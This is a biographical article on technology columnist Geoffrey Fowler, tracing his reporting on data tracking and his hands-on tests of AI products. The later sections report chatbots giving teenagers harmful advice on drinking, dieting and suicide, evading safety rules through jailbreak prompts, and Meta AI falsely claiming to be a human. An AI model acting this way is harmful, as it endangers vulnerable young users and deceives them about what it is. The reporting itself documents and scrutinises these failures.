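# The career of Geoffrey A. Fowler, technology columnist and tester of AI products

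## Education and the Wall Street Journal years, 2001 to 2017

Geoffrey A. Fowler is an American journalist who reviewed consumer technology, first for The Wall Street Journal and then for The Washington Post. He is now Head of Public Engagement at the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests the artificial intelligence (AI) products that children use. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit, runs the institute and announced his appointment when launching it in May 2026.

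For 12 years Fowler wrote a personal-technology column, judging devices, apps and services from the buyer's side and in his own voice. A columnist on this beat uses a phone for a week and tells readers whether it is worth the money, while a business reporter who covers Apple writes about its sales, executives and rivals. In *Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler*, a 2019 Harvard Magazine profile, Fowler called the business side the "Game of Thrones aspect" of the beat, meaning who is rising, who is falling and who has become a billionaire. It did not much interest him. He compared his own job to being a relationship counsellor for people and their technology.

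The Journal had published the best-known consumer technology column since 1991, when Walt Mossberg began writing "Personal Technology" every week. The Computer History Museum's *Walt Mossberg* includes a tribute from Newsweek calling him "the most powerful arbiter of consumer tastes in the computer world", and The Washington Post said his reviews could launch a product. Fowler took over part of Mossberg's job after more than a decade as a reporter and, briefly, an editor.

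### Computers and anthropology

Fowler grew up in Columbia, South Carolina. When he was six, his father, a professor of medicine, brought home an unbranded computer built by a local shop, and Fowler used it to draw. The family had to keep replacing parts, so anyone who used it learned something about how it worked inside. Fowler told Harvard Magazine that newer devices are easier to operate but harder to see into, and that he thinks companies intend some of this. He was writing a run of columns on data collection at the time, and hindsight may have made the difference seem greater to him.

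A few years later, his mother, a librarian, encouraged him to apply to the Mini Page Press Corps, a program in which the Columbia newspaper The State trained ten-year-olds to report and write stories. He later spent summers at journalism camp.

Fowler arrived at Harvard during the dot-com boom, installed network connections in student rooms and helped the college with websites. He remembers that, some years before Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook there, he and an administrator discussed putting the student houses' printed face books online and decided it was a terrible idea. In 1997 he and a fellow student, Jennifer 8. Lee, became the first webmasters of the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson.

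Fowler never took a class in computer science. He preferred an introductory course in anthropology, and graduated in 2000 with a degree in anthropology and Afro-American studies. He explained to Harvard Magazine that he had always cared more about "what the things do, or what you can do with the thing" than about how they work. Anthropologists watch how people live and try to see familiar habits as a stranger would. Applied to a telephone, that means studying how people handle it, what new manners develop around it, and who gets hurt. He then did a master's degree in social anthropology at Trinity College, Cambridge, while freelancing as a writer.

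### The foreign desk and Hong Kong

An internship at the Journal in 2001 led to a job as a news assistant on the foreign desk. His first day was 11 September 2001. Fowler was on his way by subway to the paper's office, beside the World Trade Center, and got back home before the towers fell. In the following months he helped coordinate the reporters covering Afghanistan and its neighbours. He also opened the newspaper's mail while someone was posting anthrax to journalists and politicians.

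Fowler's first front-page story, *In Digital Age, 'All Thumbs' Is a Term of Highest Praise* (Fowler, 2002), published on 17 April 2002, reported that text messaging and the small keyboards of devices like the BlackBerry were changing how people used their hands. Teenagers in Tokyo had become known as the "thumb generation", and some young people had begun to point and ring doorbells with their thumbs. A specialist in thumb development explained which muscles let humans, unlike chimpanzees, type. A New York lawyer described the "splat problem", in which a large thumb hits two keys at once, and a London barrister who had sent more than 500 messages a month for four years described his joint pain.

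The article is typical of the anthropological habit. It is largely about bodies and manners, with almost nothing on the companies' sales or prospects. It also has less evidence than his later work. The claim that thumbs were growing more muscular came from a survey of eight cities that Motorola, a mobile phone maker, had paid for. Fowler disclosed the sponsorship but tested nothing himself. The piece was an "A-hed", the Journal's name for the offbeat feature on its front page, and by 2013 he had written 49 of them.

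The Journal made him a reporter in Hong Kong in 2002. He covered media and advertising, Chinese consumers, earthquakes, the 2003 SARS epidemic, the growth of the Chinese internet and, later, the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Sources differ slightly on when he left Asia. The Washington Post's hiring announcement, reprinted in *WSJ's Fowler hired as Washington Post tech columnist* (Roush, 2017), places him in Hong Kong and China from 2002 to 2008. A Journal staff memo in *WSJ/Dow Jones names deputy tech editor* (Roush, 2013) says he spent seven years in Asia and moved to San Francisco in 2009, as does Harvard Magazine. The Journal's dates are probably more accurate, since they fit a 2002 start.

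One of his front-page reports from those years, *Chinese Internet censors face 'hacktivists' in U.S* (Fowler, 2006), dealt with censorship. It opened with a Chinese high-school student, calling himself Zivn, who found he could no longer reach Wikipedia, to which he had contributed. The government had blocked the site in October 2005. The story then moved from his error message to the censorship system that produced it. According to the ACM TechNews summary, *Chinese Censors of Internet Face 'Hacktivists' in U.S* (2006), about a dozen state agencies were monitoring some 111 million Chinese internet users, the state required bloggers to register, and activists in the United States were writing programs such as Freegate to get people past the blocks. Fowler would use this structure again, starting with one person and a screen before turning to the policy or code that explained what the person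 saw.

### San Francisco and the privacy investigations

In San Francisco, Fowler covered Amazon, eBay, Facebook and Apple, along with startups and some national news, including the fight over same-sex marriage. He was filling in as the Apple reporter when Steve Jobs died in 2011.

An early story there paired him with Julia Angwin, a Journal reporter who became the second big influence on his work. On 23 November 2009 they reported on the front page that volunteers were leaving Wikipedia faster than new ones were joining. *Is Wikipedia Dying or Just Maturing* (2009) quotes their main figure, a net loss of more than 49,000 editors from the English-language edition in the first three months of 2009, against 4,900 in the same months of 2008. The Journal's picture of an exodus rested on the counting method of one Spanish researcher, Felipe Ortega, who had analysed the site's editing histories.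 The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, disagreed. *Reports of Wikipedia's demise, prescriptions for its ills, and more* (Rje and Ross, 2009) quotes its reply that the number of people writing the encyclopedia had peaked about two and a half years earlier, dipped slightly and then held steady.

Angwin went on to lead the Journal's investigations of digital privacy, which started in July 2010 under the title "What They Know". They examined trackers, which are code in an app or web page that sends data about the user to another company. Few readers in 2010 knew how common trackers were, and the companies that ran them had little reason to explain, so the Journal measured the tracking itself. Ashkan Soltani, the main technical consultant on many of the stories, describes this work in *Wall Street Journal's "What They Know" Series*. He built software that visited websites and logged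 every tracking tool they used. On 50 sites popular with American children and teenagers, the team counted 4,123 pieces of tracking technology. In a test of 101 smartphone apps, 56 sent the phone's unique identifying number to other companies without the user's awareness or consent, and 47 sent its location.

Fowler's best-documented contribution is *Facebook in Privacy Breach* (Steel and Fowler, 2010), which he wrote with Emily Steel. The article reported on 18 October that Facebook's ten most popular apps, including the game FarmVille with its 59 million users, were all sending users' Facebook ID numbers to outside companies. The apps the Journal examined sent the numbers to at least 25 advertising and data firms.

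The leak occurred because, when someone clicks on a link, the browser normally sends the next site the address of the page they just left, in a field known as the "referer". Facebook included the user's ID number in the addresses of pages where apps ran, so the browser sent that too. Anyone who had the number could look up the person's name, even if everything else on the profile was private. A company that received it could attach a real name to browsing records that the advertising industry described as anonymous. One firm, RapLeaf, had linked the IDs to its own database of internet users and passed them to a dozen other companies. RapLeaf called the transmission unintentional, and all 12 recipients said they had not collected, stored or used the numbers.

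Facebook objected to the headline. In a letter to two members of Congress, Facebook (2010) wrote that sharing user IDs with apps exposed no private data and was "in no sense a privacy 'breach.'" This had some merit. In an interview for PBS NewsHour's *Report Top Facebook Apps Lack Privacy Protection*, Fowler said that the Journal had not found advertisers reading information that users had restricted to their friends. But Facebook's statement defended its sharing of IDs with apps, while the Journal's complaint was that apps passed them on to advertisers and data firms, which Facebook's own rules prohibited even when a user agreed to it. Facebook promised technical changes to address that problem, and several of the apps went offline after the Journal told the company what it had found.

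Fowler told PBS NewsHour that many worried users had contacted him that day, but that Facebook's membership and the time people spent on the site kept rising through every privacy dispute. Some in Silicon Valley concluded that only regulators and the press cared.

Fowler's 2012 story about two students at the University of Texas showed how a default setting could harm a particular person. A commentary at Social Justice Solutions credits the story to Fowler and gives its title as "When the most personal secrets get outed on Facebook". St. Amand's *2 Texas College Students Outed by Facebook Loophole* retells it in detail. Both students had joined the university's Queer Chorus, and both had used Facebook's privacy settings to hide their sexuality from their parents. The chorus president then added them to its Facebook discussion group, unaware that Facebook would automatically post a note about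 their membership to all their friends, including their fathers. Facebook did not ask people to approve being added to a group. One father threatened to stop paying for his daughter's car insurance and told her to leave the chorus. The other did not speak to his son for three weeks.

A Facebook spokesman expressed sympathy and said the company had to keep educating users about its "robust privacy controls". But the two students had already used those controls, and no setting available to them would have stopped the note. The two cases show that Facebook's design allowed this to happen, though not how often it did.

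By then the Journal was publishing its privacy reporting under a new title, "Watched". Its own description, reprinted in *Three Years of Privacy Stories* (2012), called it the latest part of a years-long series. *Scripps Howard Awards Honor Nation's Best 2012 Journalism* (2013) announced on 13 March that the Journal would receive the Scripps Howard Foundation's prize for distinguished service to the First Amendment, and $10,000, for "Watched". Later biographies of Fowler mention this award, but the foundation gave it to the newspaper and named no reporters. The source for Fowler's place on the winning team is the Post's 2017 hiring announcement. The award covered work done in 2012, so it did not include the 2010 investigation of Facebook apps.

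In the Future of Privacy Forum's *EPIC Honors Wall Street Journal for "What They Know" Series*, a privacy lawyer at the firm Hogan Lovells credited the series with setting the tone of the national debate and admitted that it had brought the firm a lot of business. The lawyer also recalled a technology executive complaining to Angwin that words like "surveillance" and "spying" frightened people.

### From editor to columnist

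On 3 July 2013 the Journal promoted Fowler to deputy technology editor. In a memo to staff, technology editor Jonathan Krim called him the paper's "resident anthropologist" and described him as a "player-coach" who would lead a small group of reporters and keep writing about "the intersection of tech and human lives".

He held the post for about five months. Mossberg was leaving to start a new venture, and on 16 December 2013 Krim announced in a memo that Fowler and Joanna Stern would replace him (Roush, 2013, *WSJ names Mossberg's replacements*). Stern came from ABC News and would concentrate on video. Mossberg's last column ran on 18 December (Poynter, 2013), and Stern's first appeared on 31 December. Harvard Magazine dates Fowler's start as a columnist to 2014, which is consistent with the other sources if the Journal appointed him in December and his columns began around the new year.

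The new job also required Fowler to write in his own voice. News reporters at the Journal keep themselves out of their stories, and he had done so for 12 years. He told Harvard Magazine that his editors now said "Okay, sound like you!", and he had to work out what that meant. The work was also more varied than Mossberg's weekly page had been at the start. In *WSJ launches personal tech page* (Roush, 2014), Krim outlined a mix of long reviews, one-minute video reviews, and a regular feature in which Fowler and Stern answered readers' questions on camera. For the iPhone's tenth anniversary in 2017, Fowler wrote the phone both a love letter and a hate letter, and asked people on video whether they would rather give up their iPhone or sex.

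Years later, in *The truth about covering tech at Bezos's Washington Post*, Fowler named Mossberg and Angwin as the tradition he had built on. Mossberg's column evidently gave him the form, a verdict in plain language for someone about to spend money. But a reviewer who only uses a product can judge only what a user can notice, such as the screen, battery or price, and not hidden trackers. Angwin's team had shown how to record what a product sends out and compare it with the company's promises. Fowler's usual method, the hands-on test, combines the two approaches. He uses a product as a customer would, records what it does, and compares that with what the company says. After The Washington Post hired him as its technology columnist in October 2017, he had the chance to apply this method to the data his own devices were sending out.

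## The Washington Post column, Help Desk and the awards

The Washington Post announced on 13 October 2017 that it had hired Fowler as its technology columnist, and he started ten days later. In a memo that Roush reprinted, three of the paper's editors promised that he would help readers navigate "the confusing, occasionally scary, and deeply personal world of tech". They praised his enthusiasm and scepticism, and presented the column as part of a wider expansion of the Post's technology coverage. The memo seems to describe the job as that of a guide, and it mentions privacy only in connection with the Scripps Howard award from his Journal years.

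Fowler kept working from San Francisco, and within two years privacy had become his main subject. He called it "the secret life of your data", meaning how companies collect personal information while hiding how much they take. According to Harvard Magazine, he had more freedom to advocate for consumers at the Post than at the Journal. He used that freedom to experiment on his own belongings.

### How a hands-on test worked

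Most of these experiments followed roughly the same order. Fowler began with a company's claim or something about a product that annoyed its owners. He used the product or took it apart, measured what it did, and put his findings to the company. Then he gave a verdict and told readers what they could do about it.

Fowler tested his own iPhone to check the slogan Apple was then advertising, "What happens on your iPhone stays on your iPhone," and he still cited the test years later. 9to5Mac's *Washington Post finds 5,400 app trackers sending data from an iPhone* covered it on 28 May 2019, and the Daily Herald reprinted his column as *Your iPhone is sending out information about you even while you're sleeping*.

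He could not do this just by using the phone, because trackers run invisibly. So he went to Patrick Jackson, a former National Security Agency researcher who was chief technology officer of Disconnect, which makes tracker-blocking software. Jackson connected the iPhone to a program that let them examine the data leaving the phone.

One Monday night, while Fowler slept, about a dozen marketing, research and data companies received reports from the phone. At 11:43 p.m. a firm called Amplitude got his phone number, email address and exact location. At 3:58 a.m. another, Appboy, got a digital fingerprint, a set of technical details that can identify a particular phone. The restaurant review app Yelp received his internet address every five minutes all night. A setting called "background app refresh", which Apple turned on by default, let apps do this. Some app makers schedule their trackers to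 run at night because the phone is likely to be charging then.

In one week, Fowler counted more than 5,400 trackers, not including the Yelp messages. Disconnect estimated that the trackers would have sent 1.5 gigabytes of data in a month, half the allowance of a basic AT&T phone plan at the time.

The headline figure of 5,400 probably counts each time a tracker made contact, about 32 times an hour, rather than 5,400 different companies. A whole night's traffic went to a dozen or so companies, and the food-delivery app DoorDash, which Fowler presented as typical, sent data to nine.

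Those nine also show how much the word "tracker" covers. One collected details of the phone and readings from its motion sensor to help detect fraud. Three helped DoorDash monitor the app's performance, and one of those, Segment, passed on the customer's name, email, delivery address and mobile carrier. The other five measured DoorDash's marketing. They included Facebook and Google, which were therefore notified each time Fowler opened the app. Jackson's company, Disconnect, classed eight of the nine as unwanted because it distrusted any outside firm that collects and keeps data without protective policies, such as time limits on storage. A stricter or looser definition would have changed the total. Disconnect had a commercial interest in the subject, and Fowler recommended its app to readers, though he identified Jackson's position and said that Jackson had developed the app.

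Fowler's test covered one phone for one week, so it is weak evidence about what the average iPhone sends, which depends on the apps installed. It is much better evidence against a promise that allows no exceptions, because a single violation is enough to contradict it. Citizen, an app that alerts people to nearby crime, had published a policy saying that it would not share users' names or other identifying information. Fowler found that it repeatedly sent his phone number, email and exact coordinates to Amplitude.

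Fowler then asked the companies to explain the trackers. Microsoft, Nike and The Weather Channel told him their trackers helped improve performance. Spotify referred him to its privacy policy. Yelp blamed an "unintended issue" that it thought affected 1 percent of its users, mainly people who had made reservations through Apple Maps. DoorDash said it did not allow tracking companies to sell or share the data, although its privacy policy disclaimed responsibility for what those companies did.

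Citizen removed the Amplitude tracker after Fowler found it and contacted the company, and promised to describe its data sharing more clearly. Amplitude said it kept clients' data private and did not sell it. The removal is the clearest case of a Fowler column changing a product. In a February 2026 essay, a week after the Post laid him off, Fowler wrote that his work there had "prompted changes to products and policy", but he did not say which.

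His verdict on Apple was mixed. He credited the company with encrypting much of the data in its own apps or not collecting it, and with limiting tracking in its Safari browser. He also wrote that phones running Google's Android had trackers, and that Google kept Disconnect's blocking software out of its app store. Apple replied that it required app makers to post privacy policies and ask permission before collecting data. But very few of the apps Fowler tested had policies that named the outside companies receiving the data.

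Fowler recommended the free version of Jackson's blocking app to readers and pointed out the iPhone's privacy settings. He also suggested that Apple require apps to label their trackers. Someone who opened DoorDash and saw nine notices might reconsider using it. A complete ban would not have worked, because many apps need outside services to function. Andrés Arrieta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in the column that if Apple became the internet's privacy police, it could use that power against its rivals.

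### Earphones and a banana

The batteries in Fowler's AirPods, Apple's wireless earphones, began to fail after three years. Staff at an Apple Store told him that a repair was impossible and that a new pair would cost $149, according to Harvard Magazine. He spent weeks emailing Apple to ask how long the earphones should last and whether anyone could replace the batteries. Meanwhile, he cut the earphones open with sharp dental tools and a borrowed knife for slicing plastic. He published this "autopsy" as a column and a video, and concluded that Apple was turning headphones into "expensive, disposable electronics", which harmed both customers and the environment.

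The dissection was partly for show, since the shop had already told him that repair was impossible. But it gave people something to watch while he explained a repair policy, which few would otherwise have sat through.

For another column, he took out new credit cards from Amazon and Apple, used them to buy a single banana at Target, and traced the data. Information about this deliberately trivial purchase still reached many private companies. Card tracking is harder to test than a phone because most card data moves between companies' own computers, where customers can't attach monitoring software. An outsider therefore depends more on what the companies disclose.

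Some of Fowler's tests had no serious point. When Samsung released the Galaxy Fold, a $2,000 phone with a folding screen, he asked people on the street to try opening it with one hand, and many struggled. He also kept dozens of old phones in a desk drawer to compare with new ones, partly to avoid recommending something just because it was new.

### Help Desk

On 23 September 2021 the Post launched Help Desk, a section for this kind of journalism. Roush (2021) reported the launch in *Washington Post launches “Help Desk” tech section*, and America's Newspapers, a trade association, published the Post's announcement. The Post described Help Desk as a place for readers who wanted to understand and control the technology they used every day. Christina Passariello, the technology editor, said that the paper was "putting the user, not the gadget, at the forefront of our coverage". Fowler had taken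 much the same approach since his time at the Journal.

The team consisted of Fowler, Heather Kelly, Danielle Abril, Tatum Hunter and Chris Velazco, under Yun-Hee Kim, the personal technology editor. They offered articles, visual guides, videos and live chats, and took readers' questions on the afternoon of the launch. Some of their work gave practical advice, such as how to keep a phone charged during a natural disaster or use it to prove vaccination status. The announcement also listed investigations of how large technology companies affect privacy, Fowler's specialty.

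As the section's columnist, Fowler had room to argue about whether a product should work as it did, while his colleagues' guides could simply answer a question. The Post's editors also presented Help Desk as more than an advice service, describing a mission to hold technology accountable and shape it to people's needs in a staff memo reprinted in Talking Biz News' *Washington Post hires Ovide as help desk strategy editor*.

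Shira Ovide, whom that memo welcomed from The New York Times, went on to write Tech Friend, a twice-weekly Help Desk newsletter. Talking Biz News reported that she introduced it by telling readers that her "buddy and Help Desk columnist" Fowler was their tech friend too. The section was about a year old by then, and Kim said that more than half of its readers were under 45, according to MediaPost's *'The Washington Post' Debuts Tech Newsletter*. This suggests that its audience went well beyond older people who needed help with their devices.

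### We the Users

In one column, Fowler listed what he considered the 15 worst default privacy settings at Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Apple, and explained how to change each one. Such advice helps only the people who read and follow it, and the companies can add new defaults later.

Fowler's series "We the Users" was an attempt to deal with this. Velazco, his Help Desk colleague, had coined the phrase, and Fowler adopted it as his motto. *'We the Users' Proposes Fixes for the Tech That's Failing Us*, a radio discussion on KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, introduced the series as an effort to identify products that fail people and work out how to fix them. Fowler recalled that when he began reviewing technology two decades earlier, the worst complaint about a product was usually that it cost too much or was too hard to use. Products could now also take people's data,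 spy on their children and feed them misinformation.

The change is clearest in how he expanded the AirPods complaint. In 2019 he had criticised one company's repair policy, but in "We the Users" he argued that the whole gadget industry was selling products with batteries or parts that would wear out on a fairly predictable schedule, and that it should tell buyers these "death dates". Customers can't get that information by changing a setting, so manufacturers would have to publish it, voluntarily or because a law required them to. The Post included this column in its award entry, which Online Journalism Awards' *We The Users* (2023) describes.

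Another column in the entry followed the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. Fowler warned that police in states with abortion bans could obtain the data Google held on its users. A search for emergency contraception, a clinic visit recorded by Google Maps or a message about a pregnancy test might become evidence in a criminal case. Users could limit some of this data collection, but Google decided how much to collect and how long to keep it.

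Google promised to delete some of the data. Nearly a year after the first column, when most news outlets had stopped covering the issue, Fowler tested this himself and found that Google was not consistently deleting that data. The finding does not show that his reporting got Google to fix the problem.

He later described his work at the Post as connecting "seemingly obscure tech policy issues to the apps and gadgets people use". He came to the policy through the products, much as a blocked Wikipedia page had led him to the subject of Chinese censorship in 2006.

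### Writing about the owner's company

Amazon was a particularly awkward subject because its founder, Jeff Bezos, owned the Post, and the company sold many of the products that technology columnists review, from smart speakers to doorbell cameras. Readers could reasonably suspect that any praise for them was a favour to the owner, or that the paper had toned down its criticism. Fowler's columns and investigations therefore included a disclaimer that Bezos owned the paper and that Fowler reviewed all technology "with the same critical eye".

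The columns themselves are better evidence than a disclaimer, which reveals a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Fowler argued that Amazon's Prime membership was a trap and that misleading ads were ruining its store. He also reported on Alexa's recordings of its owners, the privacy practices of Amazon's medical businesses, and how the company's power in publishing harmed public libraries. One "We the Users" piece was an interactive tour of a house full of Amazon devices, showing what each could learn about the family living there. In October 2025 he told readers "We've been played" after tracking prices during Amazon's Prime Day sale.

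In his 2026 essay, Fowler wrote that nobody at the Post had ever told him to leave Amazon alone or let him know that a column had upset Bezos. Marty Baron, the executive editor when Fowler joined the paper, used to pass on readers' approving letters about his Amazon columns. Fowler thought this independence was useful to the paper and perhaps even to Bezos.

This is Fowler's own testimony. He had little reason to flatter the Post a week after losing his job there, and the list of critical columns supports him. But he could only report what people had told him, and he might not have known about pressure on his editors. In the essay, he described Bezos as a generous and mostly silent owner for years, but noted that Bezos had recently redirected the opinion section and publicly courted Donald Trump. Fowler wondered whether the paper still cared about showing that it was independent.

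Fowler had also been willing to embarrass the Post. In his iPhone column, he named the paper's own app among those sending data to outside companies while he slept, and included the Post's explanation that the trackers were there to make sure ads worked.

### The complaint that he is too negative

Fowler told Harvard Magazine that some people in the Bay Area probably considered him too negative about technology. Companies he contacted sometimes greeted him with "We know what you do." He answered that they could then save time by giving him the information he had asked for.

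The joke does not quite answer the complaint. A columnist who looks for hidden trackers and dead batteries will mostly write about products that have them, so readers may get a worse impression of technology than a random selection of products would give. Fowler replied more seriously that he liked many of the products but objected to the terms on which companies offered them. He said people faced a false choice between constant surveillance and "living in the Stone Age". He asked, for instance, why Google could not charge five dollars a month for its home assistant instead of tracking its users. He also believed that companies could change under pressure and that younger people would eventually reject being watched.

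### Awards

Fowler's most important prize at the Post was the 2020 Gerald Loeb Award for commentary, which he won for his privacy columns under the title "A Secret Life of Your Data". He tied with Elisabeth Rosenthal of Kaiser Health News, who won for a series on American health care. Thompson (2020), in *NY Times, ProPublica and Kaiser Health win multiple Loeb Awards*, described the Loebs as the most highly regarded awards in business journalism.

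He was twice a finalist in the Online Journalism Awards but did not win. The awards site lists him as a finalist for online commentary in 2021. In 2023 "We the Users" reached the final three for a package of columns, alongside the work of Soleil Ho of the San Francisco Chronicle. Jeneé Osterheldt of The Boston Globe won, according to the Online Journalism Awards (2023) results. The Post as a whole won that year's general excellence award for large newsrooms.

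## How AI products became a main subject

AI first appeared in Fowler's column as a reason companies gave for keeping people's data. For *Alexa has been eavesdropping on you this whole time* (May 2019), he listened to four years of recordings that Amazon had saved from his Echo, a speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa. Most of the thousands of clips were trivial, such as requests for a spaghetti timer or snatches of "Downton Abbey". An Echo should record only after someone says "Alexa", but dozens of the clips had no legitimate prompt. The archive included a family conversation about medication and a friend's business deal.

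Amazon told Fowler that it had made the device 50 percent more accurate at recognising its name over the previous year, and that customers had control. Fowler disagreed with the second claim, because owners could delete old clips if they knew where to look but could stop new ones only by muting the microphone or unplugging the speaker.

When he asked companies why they kept such data, they usually cited AI. Amazon said it used the recordings to train Alexa to understand requests and accents better, and Bloomberg had recently reported that Amazon employees listened to some of them for this purpose. Noah Goodman, a computer scientist and psychologist at Stanford, told Fowler that the argument was technically reasonable because the language systems of the time had to go back over old data to learn, but Goodman did not keep a smart speaker at home. Google had already stopped saving what its assistant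 heard unless users chose otherwise, which suggests that a company could sell a voice assistant without keeping a permanent archive.

Echo owners can now choose not to save their recordings, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Fowler had asked for roughly this, as had state legislators in California and Illinois, but there is no evidence that his column caused the change.

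From 2023, companies sold chatbots, AI programs that hold conversations, to the public. Fowler could now test what an AI product did as well as what data it collected.

### Chatbots and young users

In March 2023, Fowler tried My AI, Snapchat's new chatbot, which used technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. For *Snapchat tried to make a safe AI* (2023), he told the bot that he was 15 and planning a birthday party, and it advised him on how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis. It also wrote him a 475-word school essay. When he said his parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, it recommended talking to them honestly, then explained how to move the app to a device they didn't know about. Fowler also verified a test by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, in which My AI gave a supposed 13-year-old advice about having sex with a 31-year-old.

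Fowler reported that in short chats, My AI was more careful than other chatbots, reminding him of the drinking age and refusing to give unsafe dieting advice. It failed in longer chats, when its answers stopped taking the user's age into account. He did not say how many conversations he held.

Snap, which owns Snapchat, replied that it had designed My AI to minimise harm and was working on parental controls. It also called the bot experimental and said users should not rely on it for advice. Fowler asked why, in that case, Snapchat included it.

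Fowler had noted that any harm was probably limited, since only subscribers paying $4 a month could use My AI. Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge* (2023) reported that Snap said in early April it was adjusting the bot, and on 19 April Fortune (2023) reported that Snap was opening it to everyone. In a later review, Common Sense Media still found it easy to get similar answers using accounts that posed as underage users, so Fowler's results were not limited to his own chats.

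His column of 7 August 2023, which Gulf News reprinted as *AI is acting 'pro-anorexia' and tech companies aren't stopping it*, built on an experiment by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful online content. The center had tested three chatbots and three image generators with 20 prompts about eating disorders, and they produced harmful material 41 percent of the time. Fowler repeated the tests and got even more harmful responses. He thought this was probably because of the randomness in how these systems generate content.

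The researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble, so the 41 percent does not estimate what an ordinary user would see. Some prompts included "jailbreaks", wording meant to get past a product's safety rules. Snap commented only on the jailbreaks, which it said it could not reproduce. But My AI also gave Fowler harmful answers without a jailbreak, although in March it had refused to give him unsafe dieting advice.

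Google promised to remove one response from its chatbot, Bard, and Stability AI said it had added eating-disorder prompts to the filters on its image generator. Fowler tried again five days after each reply and still got a diet plan from Bard and images from Stability AI's product. OpenAI said its systems could not always detect a user's intent, and Midjourney, another maker of image software, never answered. Several companies pointed out that their chatbots had included warnings, but psychologists told Fowler that people with eating disorders may ignore them.

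Two years later he reported on Meta AI, the chatbot in Instagram and Facebook. *Instagram's chatbot helped teen accounts plan suicide* (2025) appeared on 28 August 2025, the day Common Sense Media (2025) released the study behind it. Adult testers, working with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab, had spent two months talking to Meta AI through nine accounts registered to teenagers. In some conversations about self-harm, the bot helped with the planning. It intervened appropriately, for example by giving the number of a crisis line, only about one time in five. The bot also claimed to be a real person, with a family and memories of school corridors.

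In Fowler's own, shorter test, Meta AI's responses about suicide were less alarming than in the study. When he raised suicide bluntly, Meta AI often shut down the conversation and sometimes gave a hotline number. He told readers that he had not been able to hold conversations as long or as realistic as the study's. As with My AI, a quick check could make the product look safer than it was. His results on eating disorders were closer to the study's. Meta AI gave him dangerous dieting advice, saved remarks about his test account's weight in its "memory", and then brought up weight loss in unrelated chats.

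Meta said that content encouraging suicide or eating disorders was "not permitted, period" and that it was looking into both the advice and the memories. In October, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off teenagers' one-on-one chats with Meta's AI characters. Common Sense Media had gone much further, asking for a ban on anyone under 18 using Meta AI. Fowler went to work for the nonprofit the following spring, but he had been covering chatbots and teenagers since 2023.

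### Detectors, tax advice and phone summaries

In other early tests, Fowler checked whether AI products could do what their makers claimed. Turnitin, a software company with a plagiarism checker used by 2.1 million teachers, was about to add a detector of AI writing that it said was 98 percent accurate and wrongly flagged human work less than 1 percent of the time. For *We tested a new ChatGPT-detector for teachers. It flagged an innocent student* (2023), published on 1 April, five high school students made 16 writing samples, some their own, some ChatGPT's and some mixed. The detector got six right and three wrong, and Fowler gave it partial credit for the other seven.

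A chatbot builds sentences from probable next words, so its prose tends to be what a Turnitin executive called "extremely consistently average". Turnitin's detector looks for that quality. Students also write this way when a subject has set phrases, which is probably why the detector attributed about half of an original essay on socialism by the student Lucy Goetz to AI in January. By late March Turnitin had made the detector more cautious, and it attributed only 8 percent of her essay to AI, but it also missed more text that ChatGPT had written.

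Goetz's case is only weak evidence against Turnitin's figure of 1 percent. If the software wrongly flagged one human essay in 100, it would have about a 15 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 16 human essays. The chance would be somewhat lower for Fowler's 16, because they included ChatGPT's work. But even a low error rate can hurt many people. Turnitin soon ran the detector on more than 38 million essays, and 1 percent of 38 million is 380,000.

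In his follow-up, *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That's a Big Problem For Teachers*, Fowler reported that Turnitin had revised its account of the detector's errors. The company now said the detector wrongly flagged 4 percent of individual sentences, and its figure of less than 1 percent applied to documents rated as more than 20 percent AI-written. Below that level, Turnitin gave no error rate and marked scores with an asterisk. Goetz's score of 8 percent was in this less reliable range. After the first test, Turnitin had also added a caution that a score might not indicate cheating.

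In March 2024, Fowler again used 16 trials, this time to test the chatbots that TurboTax and H&R Block had added to their tax software. Two tax professionals helped him judge the answers for *TurboTax and H&R Block's AI chatbots are giving bad tax advice* (2024). TurboTax's bot failed on more than half the questions, mostly by giving irrelevant answers. After seeing his results, its maker, Intuit, changed how the bot found answers, and in a second round the bot was unhelpful on a quarter of the questions. H&R Block's bot gave unhelpful answers to more than 30 percent. It stayed on topic more often but confidently recommended an incorrect filing status.

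Both companies objected that Fowler had judged the chatbots apart from the rest of their software, which checks returns in other ways. H&R Block added that some of his questions were niche or not specific enough. Fowler replied that a wrong answer was wrong wherever it appeared, and that customers would not accept such excuses from a human tax preparer. His second point is stronger. Error checks elsewhere in the software could reduce the harm from a bad answer, but customers ask a tax chatbot questions because they don't know how to phrase them like an expert.

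Fowler called his results "anecdotal" and said that both companies had refused to disclose their own accuracy data. Shaw reported in *Do Not 'Solely Rely' on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate* that the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the US tax agency, cited the test that June when warning people not to rely solely on AI tax advice. H&R Block replied that its review of customer conversations did not suggest a significant number of wrong answers. Its statement did not include an error rate, although the company had the data to settle the matter.

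In September 2024 Fowler reviewed a test version of Apple Intelligence, the AI features Apple was promoting with its new iPhone. TechSpot reported that he liked searching for photos in ordinary language and editing images, but found that the software invented facts and wrote nonsensical summaries of alerts from a video doorbell. Apple stressed that the software was unfinished. In a passage that Siegler quotes in *Apple's Tricky Touting of a More Muted Intelligence*, Fowler explained that he normally didn't review unfinished software, but he made an exception because of the time Apple had spent on it.

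Fowler partly met Apple's objection by reviewing the features again when Apple released them to the public in October. After months of testing, he still found that they did little and seemed to drain his battery faster, as he said in *Tech expert reviews the highlights and lowlights of new Apple Intelligence*. He later complained that Apple's summary of a Post news alert got every fact wrong, according to Fast Company's *It's time for Apple to press pause on its AI news summaries*.

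### Thirty-one-dollar eggs and a browser with a memory

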